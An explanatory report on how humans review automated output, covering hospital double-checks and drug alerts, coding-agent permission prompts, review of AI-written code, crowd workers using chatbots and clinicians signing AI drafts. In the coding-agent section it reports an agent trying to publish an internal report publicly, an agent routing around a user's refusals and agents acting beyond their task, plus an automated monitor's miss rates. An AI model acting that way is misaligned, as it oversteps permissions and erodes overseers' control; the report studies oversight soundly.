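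Zhao and colleagues' review also lists interruptions, crowded medicine rooms and junior nurses' reluctance to challenge senior ones as obstacles. Completion also varies by type of step. In a British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently double-checked the dose calculation in fewer than a third of cases. Yet independence probably helps most with this calculation, because a nurse who has already heard the answer has little reason to do the sum.

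The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* missed errors only when it hadn't looked, but nurses in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* also missed errors in steps they had checked. The researchers observed 29 errors that were already present when the nurses double-checked a drug. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 of them the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a proper double-check. Ordinary wards may differ from these simulations, but the results suggest that making nurses look would solve only part of the problem.

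### Why clinicians dismiss most drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, prescribing software can check it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and show a warning. The doctor then changes the prescription or overrides the alert, sometimes after choosing a reason from a menu. The doctor is reviewing a computer's output, but that output is a warning about the doctor's own decision.

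Clinicians override most medication alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, a study of Canadian hospital records, found that clinicians overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts shown in 2023. A recent review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites earlier research in which override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

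Inattention pushes the override rate in opposite directions depending on the task. A person who approves AI drafts without reading them overrides almost none, while a doctor who closes alerts without reading them overrides nearly 100%, because dismissing an alert is the quickest way back to work. But careful reviewers can also have rates near either extreme, if the drafts are nearly always right or the alerts are nearly always irrelevant.

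*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in the system it examined were appropriate in content, but many didn't matter for the particular patient. For example, a warning that two drugs together can damage the kidneys may be pharmacologically correct but add nothing if the doctor has already arranged daily blood tests.

Other alerts go to the wrong person or appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes two cases where an override was the sensible response. In one, an alert meant for staff admitting patients to hospital also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record. In the other, an alert prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part of the job.

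Narrower alerts can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 845 of 1,412 (60%) when the patient had a previous record of taking such painkillers, but only 37 of 949 (4%) when there was no such record.

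That pattern suggests the clinicians considered the patient's history and didn't dismiss everything by reflex. It doesn't show that they were right, because a patient who was fine on one course of painkillers may still be harmed by the next.

A high override rate can be dangerous even when most overrides are correct. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that after many false alarms, clinicians can start overriding alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. The override rate alone doesn't show whether they are using judgement. If 50 of 1,000 alerts are important, a doctor who acts on exactly those 50 has an override rate of 95%, and so does a doctor who picks 50 without reading them.

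Logged reasons could help to tell these doctors apart, but only if somebody verifies them. "Will monitor" shows which menu item the doctor chose, and a later blood test would be evidence that the doctor meant it. Even the list of alerts may be incomplete. When the Canadian study compared 65 overridden alerts with patients' charts by hand, the two agreed in only 88% of cases because some alerts were missing from the charts. The comparison did not test the quality of the doctors' decisions.

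### Paper notes and the wrong time in the record

Workarounds are common in the rest of the patient record too. *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) reviewed 62 studies, excluding bar-code systems, and identified 22 reasons for workarounds and 8 attributes of them. For example, a doctor may want to enter 3.75 mg when the menu offers only 2.5 or 5. Other systems require information that neither the clinician nor the patient has. Some staff don't trust a new system and keep using the old one.

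The attributes describe the workaround itself, including whether it is avoidable, whether it has become part of the daily routine, whether colleagues share it, whether management has approved it and whether it leads to further workarounds. This typology helps describe a workaround but gives little information about how common each type is, and Blijleven and colleagues say that it still needs testing in practice.

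Clinicians still use paper to jot down keywords that jog their memory. They also write on paper during a consultation because they would rather face the patient than the screen, then type up the notes. Sutherland and colleagues saw almost everyone on the three wards they studied carrying a printed handover sheet, which staff used to plan the shift and keep track of finished tasks.

A nurse who types up paper notes later can leave accurate entries with the wrong times, like the clerk who enters a week's invoice checks on Friday. The delay can also affect care. If a nurse takes a child's temperature at 9:10 and types it in at 11:40, a doctor who opens the record at 10:00 has to make decisions without the reading. Bar-code logs can also show a drug as given too early, when nurses document it before the patient takes it. Anyone who reconstructs work from event logs has to allow for both late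 and early entries.

### Redesigns and what happened next

Koppel and colleagues argue that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. They report that changes to the scanning software and to hospital rules reduced several workarounds during their study, but they don't give before-and-after counts. The battery replacement is a good example of this approach because it removed a reason for the override without requiring nurses to try harder.

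New technology can also add obstacles. Hospital managers on one of the English wards hoped that bar-code scanning would enforce the second check. Staff had to print new wristbands when children arrived, and the printers often failed. Colleagues borrowed the laptops for other work, and spilled liquid medicine made labels unreadable. One nurse said that struggling with the bar code would delay care, so the nurse would override it and sign manually. A pharmacy manager thought the system should be removed if it wasn't working, but said that some ward managers liked its data.

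Evidence on whether electronic systems help double-checking is mixed. Dutch nurses in one of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed said that scanning saved time, because the software could do five of the seven checking steps. In Sydney, the odds that a nurse completed a mandatory double-check were 28% lower with electronic charts than with paper ones. The Sydney researchers suggest that it took two nurses longer to log in than to sign a sheet.

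The obvious way to redesign alerts is to show fewer of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and selected its alerts more carefully, which cut their number by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept the rest.

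Another option is to vary how hard an alert is to dismiss. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a specialty hospital's software sorted warnings into three levels. It intercepted 97% of the problem prescriptions at the mandatory level, 54% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so forcefulness may not explain all of the difference. Doctors may also change a prescription just to get past the screen, so the 97% is weak evidence that they paid attention to the warnings. But the 52,146 reminders seem to have achieved almost nothing while adding to what doctors had to click through.

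Only four of the 14 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review examined ways to improve double-checking. Training combined with visual reminders and co-signing tools raised compliance, as did regular feedback and audits that used bar codes. Zhao and colleagues describe these evaluations as limited and inconsistent, and note that researchers often measure compliance by whether staff documented a second check, which needn't mean that the check was independent. A prompt for a second signature can easily produce more signatures even if the first nurse still tells the second the answer.

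Some hospitals have stopped double-checking everything. The Sydney researchers describe an outpatient cancer centre in Singapore where the double-check had become a "ritualistic chant". The centre tried to make the checks independent, failed, and dropped the requirement. Reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four. This is weak evidence that the change was safe, because incident reports include only the errors that somebody noticed and wrote down.

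## Permission prompts, code review and paid ratings in AI development

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and do related tasks, such as reading files, installing packages and running commands. Many agents ask the developer for permission before a risky step. Like a hospital's drug alert, the prompt interrupts someone who is busy and goes away with one click, but here the click is an approval. A developer who approves every prompt without reading it therefore leaves a log that shows human approval for every request.

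### What an approval covers

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, edits two files and then needs to run a command. The software shows the command and waits for the developer, who can usually allow it once, allow it and similar commands from then on, or refuse.

Permission prompts exist because a command can do damage that nobody would notice by reading the finished code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company involving its coding agent, Claude Code. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

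An approval shows that somebody allowed a command, but they may not have known what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions go through without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

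Refusals can be ambiguous too. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A log would record which commands the human refused, but not whether the human objected to the whole approach.

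Many developers don't keep a log of this kind. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 41 reported logging or auditing what the agent did.

### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

In an August 2026 announcement, Anthropic published figures on how people use Claude Code's permission prompts. Users approve 97% of the prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly as broad as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

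The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are probably harmless. As with doctors' override rates, a developer who refuses the dangerous commands and one who refuses the same number at random would have the same approval rate.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve permission prompts by reflex, and points out that the same users push back more on plans. This comparison is suggestive, but the two decisions differ. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. Plans are also fewer and easier to judge than a line of code.

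The standing rules and switched-off prompts are clearer evidence, since they show that many developers have chosen not to review individual commands. That may be sensible when the agent works in an isolated test environment. But an organisation whose policy requires a human to approve each command should check its developers' settings as well as its approval log, because commands that ran without a prompt won't appear in the log as approvals or refusals.

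### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran an experiment using a permission prompt that it knew testers should reject. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

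The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that examines each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both stopped the same 137 commands.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
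|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering one prompt after another. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment for the dangerous prompt at random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, the late group would contain more of them, and the catch rate would fall even if nobody got tired.

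The experiment probably underestimates how well developers protect their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a dangerous command is less alarming in an environment built for a study. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of those who answered the permission questions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, as the observed nurses in Sydney probably did.

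Anthropic was also promoting the automated check when it published the comparison, and it left out the check's false alarm rate, which readers need. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports that only about 10% of sessions have at least one block, but that doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

Human approval performed much better in an academic experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven went beyond what the participant had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

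The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that decided case by case and 14.5 points less than automated review. Yan's counts imply that standing rules blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, which would put case-by-case approval at roughly 60% and automated review at about 54%. The gap between case-by-case approval and automated review is small enough that it could easily be chance.

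Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They had just practised judging examples, they faced at most 18 prompts, and the actions were everyday ones they could understand. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these advantages mattered most, but 13.6% clearly isn't a fixed limit on what human approval can achieve.

The standing rules failed because participants chose to be consulted and then approved most of what the agent asked for, which Anthropic's figures can't show. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a human approval. Each approval was a real decision, but it let through something the person hadn't requested.

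### Why developers stop reading

Developers describe approval fatigue much as nurses and clerks did in earlier studies of workarounds. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said reading every request was exhausting. Another said clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. A third had worried about permissions at first, then noticed the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

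In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and some people who believe they read carefully might still have approved Anthropic's dangerous command.

Salerno and colleagues warn software companies against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Some permission systems learn from a user's past decisions and stop asking about similar actions. If the user was clicking "allow" to meet a deadline, the system will learn from approvals that weren't real decisions and keep applying them when there is no deadline.

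Wu and colleagues found that 105 of their respondents carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Familiarity with the risks doesn't seem to help much either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

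That last result probably doesn't mean that hearing about accidents makes people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. The gap persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but other differences could explain it. More worryingly, developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. Organisations can't assume that people will review actions more closely when more is at stake.

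### Should an automated check replace the prompts?

Based on its results, Anthropic has made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic uses the same default for its own staff.

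The best argument for the change is that developers were unlikely to read the prompts carefully anyway. Many had already switched them off or written broad rules, so for them an imperfect check replaces no check. An automated check also doesn't get tired. In the experiment, adding the testers' decisions to the check's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

Letting software approve commands also makes the records more accurate, because the log shows that software made the decision. If a person approves a hundred commands without reading them, an auditor may mistake the logged approvals for real oversight.

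Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weak evidence, because users chose which mode to work in and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

One argument against the change is that the check also makes mistakes. It allowed 116 of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic notes that these attacks were designed to find failures, so the miss rate on ordinary work should be lower. Without a false alarm rate, outsiders can't tell how much useful work the check blocks.

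A developer may also know things that the check has to infer. Two-thirds of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Several interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked, such as one that changed other projects in the same workspace. Anthropic's check compares actions with the user's instructions, but these omit much of what a developer knows about the task.

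*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two alternatives to asking a person to approve every action or letting a model decide. The first is a sandbox, an isolated area in which an agent can act without asking. Anthropic reports that using one cut the number of prompts by 84%, but a sandbox protects the rest of the system only if somebody has configured it correctly. The second is to have people approve a plan instead of each step. The paper also points out that the most common prompts contain the least information, often just a one-line raw command, while plans and previews of file changes are much easier to judge.

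This evidence strongly supports removing routine prompts. It gives much weaker support for removing people from rare, irreversible decisions, and Anthropic doesn't argue for that. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on). That advice depends on developers recognising such changes, which may be easier if they haven't just approved many harmless commands.

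### Ninety per cent AI-written code, and fewer human reviews

Developers usually check finished code through pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before someone merges them into the shared version. The hosting service records each comment and approval, so organisations can easily count reviews.

The best long-run evidence on how AI affects these reviews comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The study followed a mid-sized software company with 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

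| Share of all pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as written by AI | near 0% | about 90% |
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company met its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

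The fall from 89% to 68% therefore understates the change. Human reviewers approved without comment a little over half of the pull requests they handled in the earlier period, and about 70% by the end. Some of those silent approvals will have been pro forma, and others will have come from people who read good code closely and had nothing to add.

Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code more lightly than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. The overall decline more likely happened because there was too much to review.

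The company also didn't speed up its more thorough reviews. Before the surge, 90% of merged pull requests with a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its code through this kind of review.

It's less clear whether the missing reviews did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise. After allowing for how busy developers were, they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost reviews may rarely have caught serious errors, automated reviewers may have caught them instead, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the results rule out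 only a sudden drop in quality.

This evidence comes from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it. He and his colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound. The strain on reviewers may also be near the upper end, because companies that produce less AI-written code have less to review.

### When a human comment is an instruction to a machine

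Public code offers a larger sample but a less complete record. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They found no recorded review for 61%, reviews only by other AI agents for 23%, and visible human participation in 16%.

Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same projects and found human participation in 30.1% of those written by AI and 30.8% of those written by humans. The 16% alone is therefore weak evidence that people approve AI-written code without scrutiny, because whatever keeps participation low in these projects also affects human-written code.

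The larger difference was in what people wrote. On AI-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting problem, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who gives an agent an instruction may have studied the code first, but the instruction isn't an assessment of the code. A dashboard that counts human comments would not distinguish instructions from assessments.

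The studies also define "review" differently, so the 16% and the 68% can't be compared. Duma and colleagues had to classify pull requests without comments as not reviewed, even if somebody had silently approved them. In the study by He and colleagues, a silent approval counted as a human review.

Some evidence suggests that people put more effort into reviewing AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from an AI. The extra rounds may reflect greater care, or the code may just have needed more correction.

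Suspicion of AI-written code doesn't seem to be enough to produce a better review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but they described much the same range of checks for both. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

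### Oversight that happens before the review

A review log covers only one part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers in July and August 2025 and identified four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result. They put a lot of effort into planning but rarely watched the agent in real time, partly because they had already split the work into small pieces.

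The developers also used shortcuts when reviewing. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one developer hoped that reliable tests would eventually remove the need to look at the code. But tests can miss errors. If the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

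Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. The agents answer separately, so this has some of the benefit of an independent check, but two models can easily make the same mistake.

One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues' decisions depended on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. The same person might be much less strict with a prototype. Several participants said they let agents run freely when they only needed something for a demonstration.

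Agents had become much more capable by the time Salerno and colleagues ran their study a year later. In their survey, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, 52% checked the result at the end, and 40% let agents run with little monitoring. Respondents could again choose several answers, and many probably do all three at different times. Deadlines also affected how much people checked. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would test it without reading any of it and ship it if it worked.

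A review log can understate oversight as well as exaggerate it. A developer who spends an hour on the plan, restricts the agent to a single folder and checks the tests may leave only an approval with no comments in the log. An organisation that wants credit for that work would have to keep the plan, a record of the restrictions and the test results along with the approval.

AI companies have published little about how much of their own AI-written code people review. Anthropic's announcement covers commands in detail but doesn't give the share of finished code that its engineers read. Boonstra (2026) reports in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* that the bottleneck for her team in Google's Office of the CTO has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. This matches what He and colleagues found, but it describes only one team. Neither account lets an outsider work out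 how often the company's engineers find mistakes in AI-written code.

### Paid human judgements that may come from AI

AI developers and researchers pay people through online platforms to label texts, compare answers or write examples, and they use the results to train and test models. The record typically links an answer to a worker's account, but it looks the same if the worker copied the answer from a chatbot. A test that is supposed to compare a model with human judgement may then compare it with another model, or with itself.

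Researchers estimated in 2023 how many crowd workers used chatbots, but the tools have changed so much that those estimates are now mainly of historical interest. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on the platform Prolific reported using language models to answer open-ended questions. The true share may be higher, since some people won't admit it.

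That figure applies to written answers and probably shouldn't be applied to simple ratings. A worker choosing between two options can click one faster than they can consult a chatbot, so they have less reason to use AI, though they can still click without reading.

Researchers try to prevent AI use by disabling copy and paste, showing the task as an image, or telling people not to use it. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, these measures can reduce AI use but don't eliminate it.

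Quality checks may reward AI use. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 American crowd workers, disabled copying and pasting, and screened for bots. Language models' labels agreed with those of the study's other human annotators more often than the crowd workers' labels did. If a platform scores workers by how well they agree with trusted human labels, someone who secretly uses a good model could score higher than someone who does the work honestly.

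Wu and colleagues ran into the problem in their survey of how developers supervise AI. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. The exclusions included 251 from respondents who had finished suspiciously fast and five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. One answer they excluded after a manual review began "A strong survey response would be:". They note that AI agents can also pass attention checks and write humanlike answers.

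## Clinicians signing messages and notes drafted by AI

Doctors and nurses now sign many documents drafted by a language model, including replies to patients' messages and consultation notes. They can change any part of a draft before signing it, but the finished document doesn't show how much they changed, if anything.

### How a draft becomes a signed document

Many patients can write to their doctor through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. At hospitals that use AI drafting, a language model drafts a reply to each message, and the draft appears on the clinician's screen. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a large New York health system where clinicians could start with the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply screen.

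*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how an AI scribe produces consultation notes. A microphone in a phone or computer picks up the conversation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. A language model then writes a note from the transcript, and the clinician edits and signs it. Each step has only the output of the step before, so if a doctor feels a lump but doesn't mention it aloud, the model has no record of it.

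Kuhn points out that clinicians remain responsible for the notes they sign, but a signature doesn't show that the clinician compared the note with what was said. A clinician is at least better placed to check than the insurance claims handler who had no access to the medical file, because the clinician was in the room, though that advantage shrinks if they sign several days later.

Besides the signature, hospital record systems log what staff click and when, and a scribe company may keep the recording, the transcript and the first draft. With all of these, an investigator could work out what the AI left out and what the clinician changed. But according to *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), products differ in what they keep, and automatic deletion of recordings and transcripts is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but leaves an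 auditor with nothing to compare the note with.

### Nineteen of 20 doctors sent an error

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation. Four drafts contained errors planted to test whether reviewers would catch them. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

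At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five noticed the problem with the child. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply containing an error.

For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error and at most nine sent the text unedited, so at least four edited the draft and still missed the error. A log that showed only whether a clinician had edited the draft would make those physicians look careful.

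Afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent an error, at least 14 of those 15 had sent one. Their opinion is understandable, because most of the drafts were fine and they didn't know about the errors they had missed.

A simulation this small can't give a precise catch rate. If five of 20 doctors catch an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The researchers also decided how many drafts would be wrong, so the results don't show how often real patients receive bad advice. In practice, doctors might take more care with a child they know, or less care with the last 40 messages of the day. Some might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft, so it isn't clear how many misses the AI caused.

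The experiment does show that practising doctors can approve dangerous drafts when they have the chance to correct them.

### Drafts that clinicians don't use

In real clinics, staff ignore most drafts. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, used audit logs to track how 75 health professionals in the New York system used drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. When the software showed a draft, the professionals chose to start with it 19.4% of the time. Better instructions to the model raised this rate from 12% to 20% during the study. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, list rates from 12% to about 36% in other live systems.

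One reason may be that the drafts save little time. In New York, replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for those written from scratch. That comparison leaves out the time clinicians spent on drafts they rejected. The software also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations that suggests correcting a draft may take longer than writing a reply.

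A clinician who ignores the draft and writes a new reply would also be working around the software in a hospital that expected staff to use the drafts. In the New York system this wasn't strictly a workaround, because starting from scratch was one of the official options.

Writing a new reply may also be the more careful choice. A clinician who hasn't read the draft has to work out independently what the patient needs, as in a proper double-check. The doctor answering the message about the sick child could accept the draft's diagnosis of a stomach bug by doing nothing, but would have had to think of a diagnosis if there had been no draft. However, doctors also make mistakes, and some replies written from scratch are hurried one-line answers.

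The audit log records which option the clinician chose, but not why they chose it or whether they read the draft before rejecting it. A target for draft use, like a target for fewer scanner overrides, could make review worse because staff might accept drafts they would otherwise reject.

Clinicians who use a draft usually change it. In one of the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. This is far below the 35% to 45% in Biro and colleagues' simulation, but the figures measure different things because staff in the pilot could ignore drafts they disliked, while physicians in the simulation had to review all 18.

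### What doctors change in a drafted note

In June 2025, the emergency department of St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne offered an AI scribe to 63 doctors, and 20 of them used it. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcript, draft and final note for 248 patient visits. The median draft had 168 words. Doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero.

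Most of what the doctors added was information the scribe had picked up but left out of the draft. Of their 872 additions, 722 (83%) contained information already in the transcript. The researchers matched additions to transcripts using language-model methods, so the exact share is uncertain, but the result suggests that these doctors noticed and repaired many omissions.

The lack of deletions may mean that the drafts contained very little that was false, or that the doctors left false statements in. Akhlaghi and colleagues didn't check the signed notes for remaining errors.

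The study's estimate that the scribe saved 7.1 hours also assumes that doctors read every draft in full at a typical adult reading speed, which would take 3.1 hours for all 248 drafts. The researchers, whose affiliations include the scribe's maker, did not time the doctors. Doctors who skipped the reading would have saved more time than estimated.

Careful editing might take much longer than the model allows. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, editing the 248 notes would have taken 18.6 hours, more than the 17.4 hours the Melbourne researchers allowed for typing them from scratch. The simulated notes may have been longer or harder, so this doesn't prove that the scribe saved no time, but any saving depends on how thoroughly doctors review the notes.

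*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot with 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis. The scribe company supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of these notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

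A clinician may read a note and leave it unedited because it needs no changes. Physicians in the same pilot rated 356 drafts and had no concerns about 68% of them, so many drafts may have been fit to sign as they stood. But 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of unedited notes to detect changes in how carefully physicians review. A rise could mean that physicians are reviewing less carefully or that the AI scribe has improved, so the hospital would also need to check some of the notes for errors.

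When clinicians do edit, they mostly change medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 7% language style (an edit could fall into several categories). One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Clinicians also made diagnoses less definite, such as by changing "due to" to "likely due to".

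These edits are good evidence that some clinicians read their drafts closely. They don't show how common close reading is, because the researchers selected notes that clinicians had edited. The researchers also didn't check whether the final versions were correct.

Clinicians may also edit a draft heavily for reasons other than errors. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at Irvine. Some corrected serious mistakes, such as a spouse's transplant history attributed to the patient. Others added details that billing rules required, used more cautious wording to reduce their legal risk, or cut text that was too long. A measure of how much the text changed would count all of these as editing.

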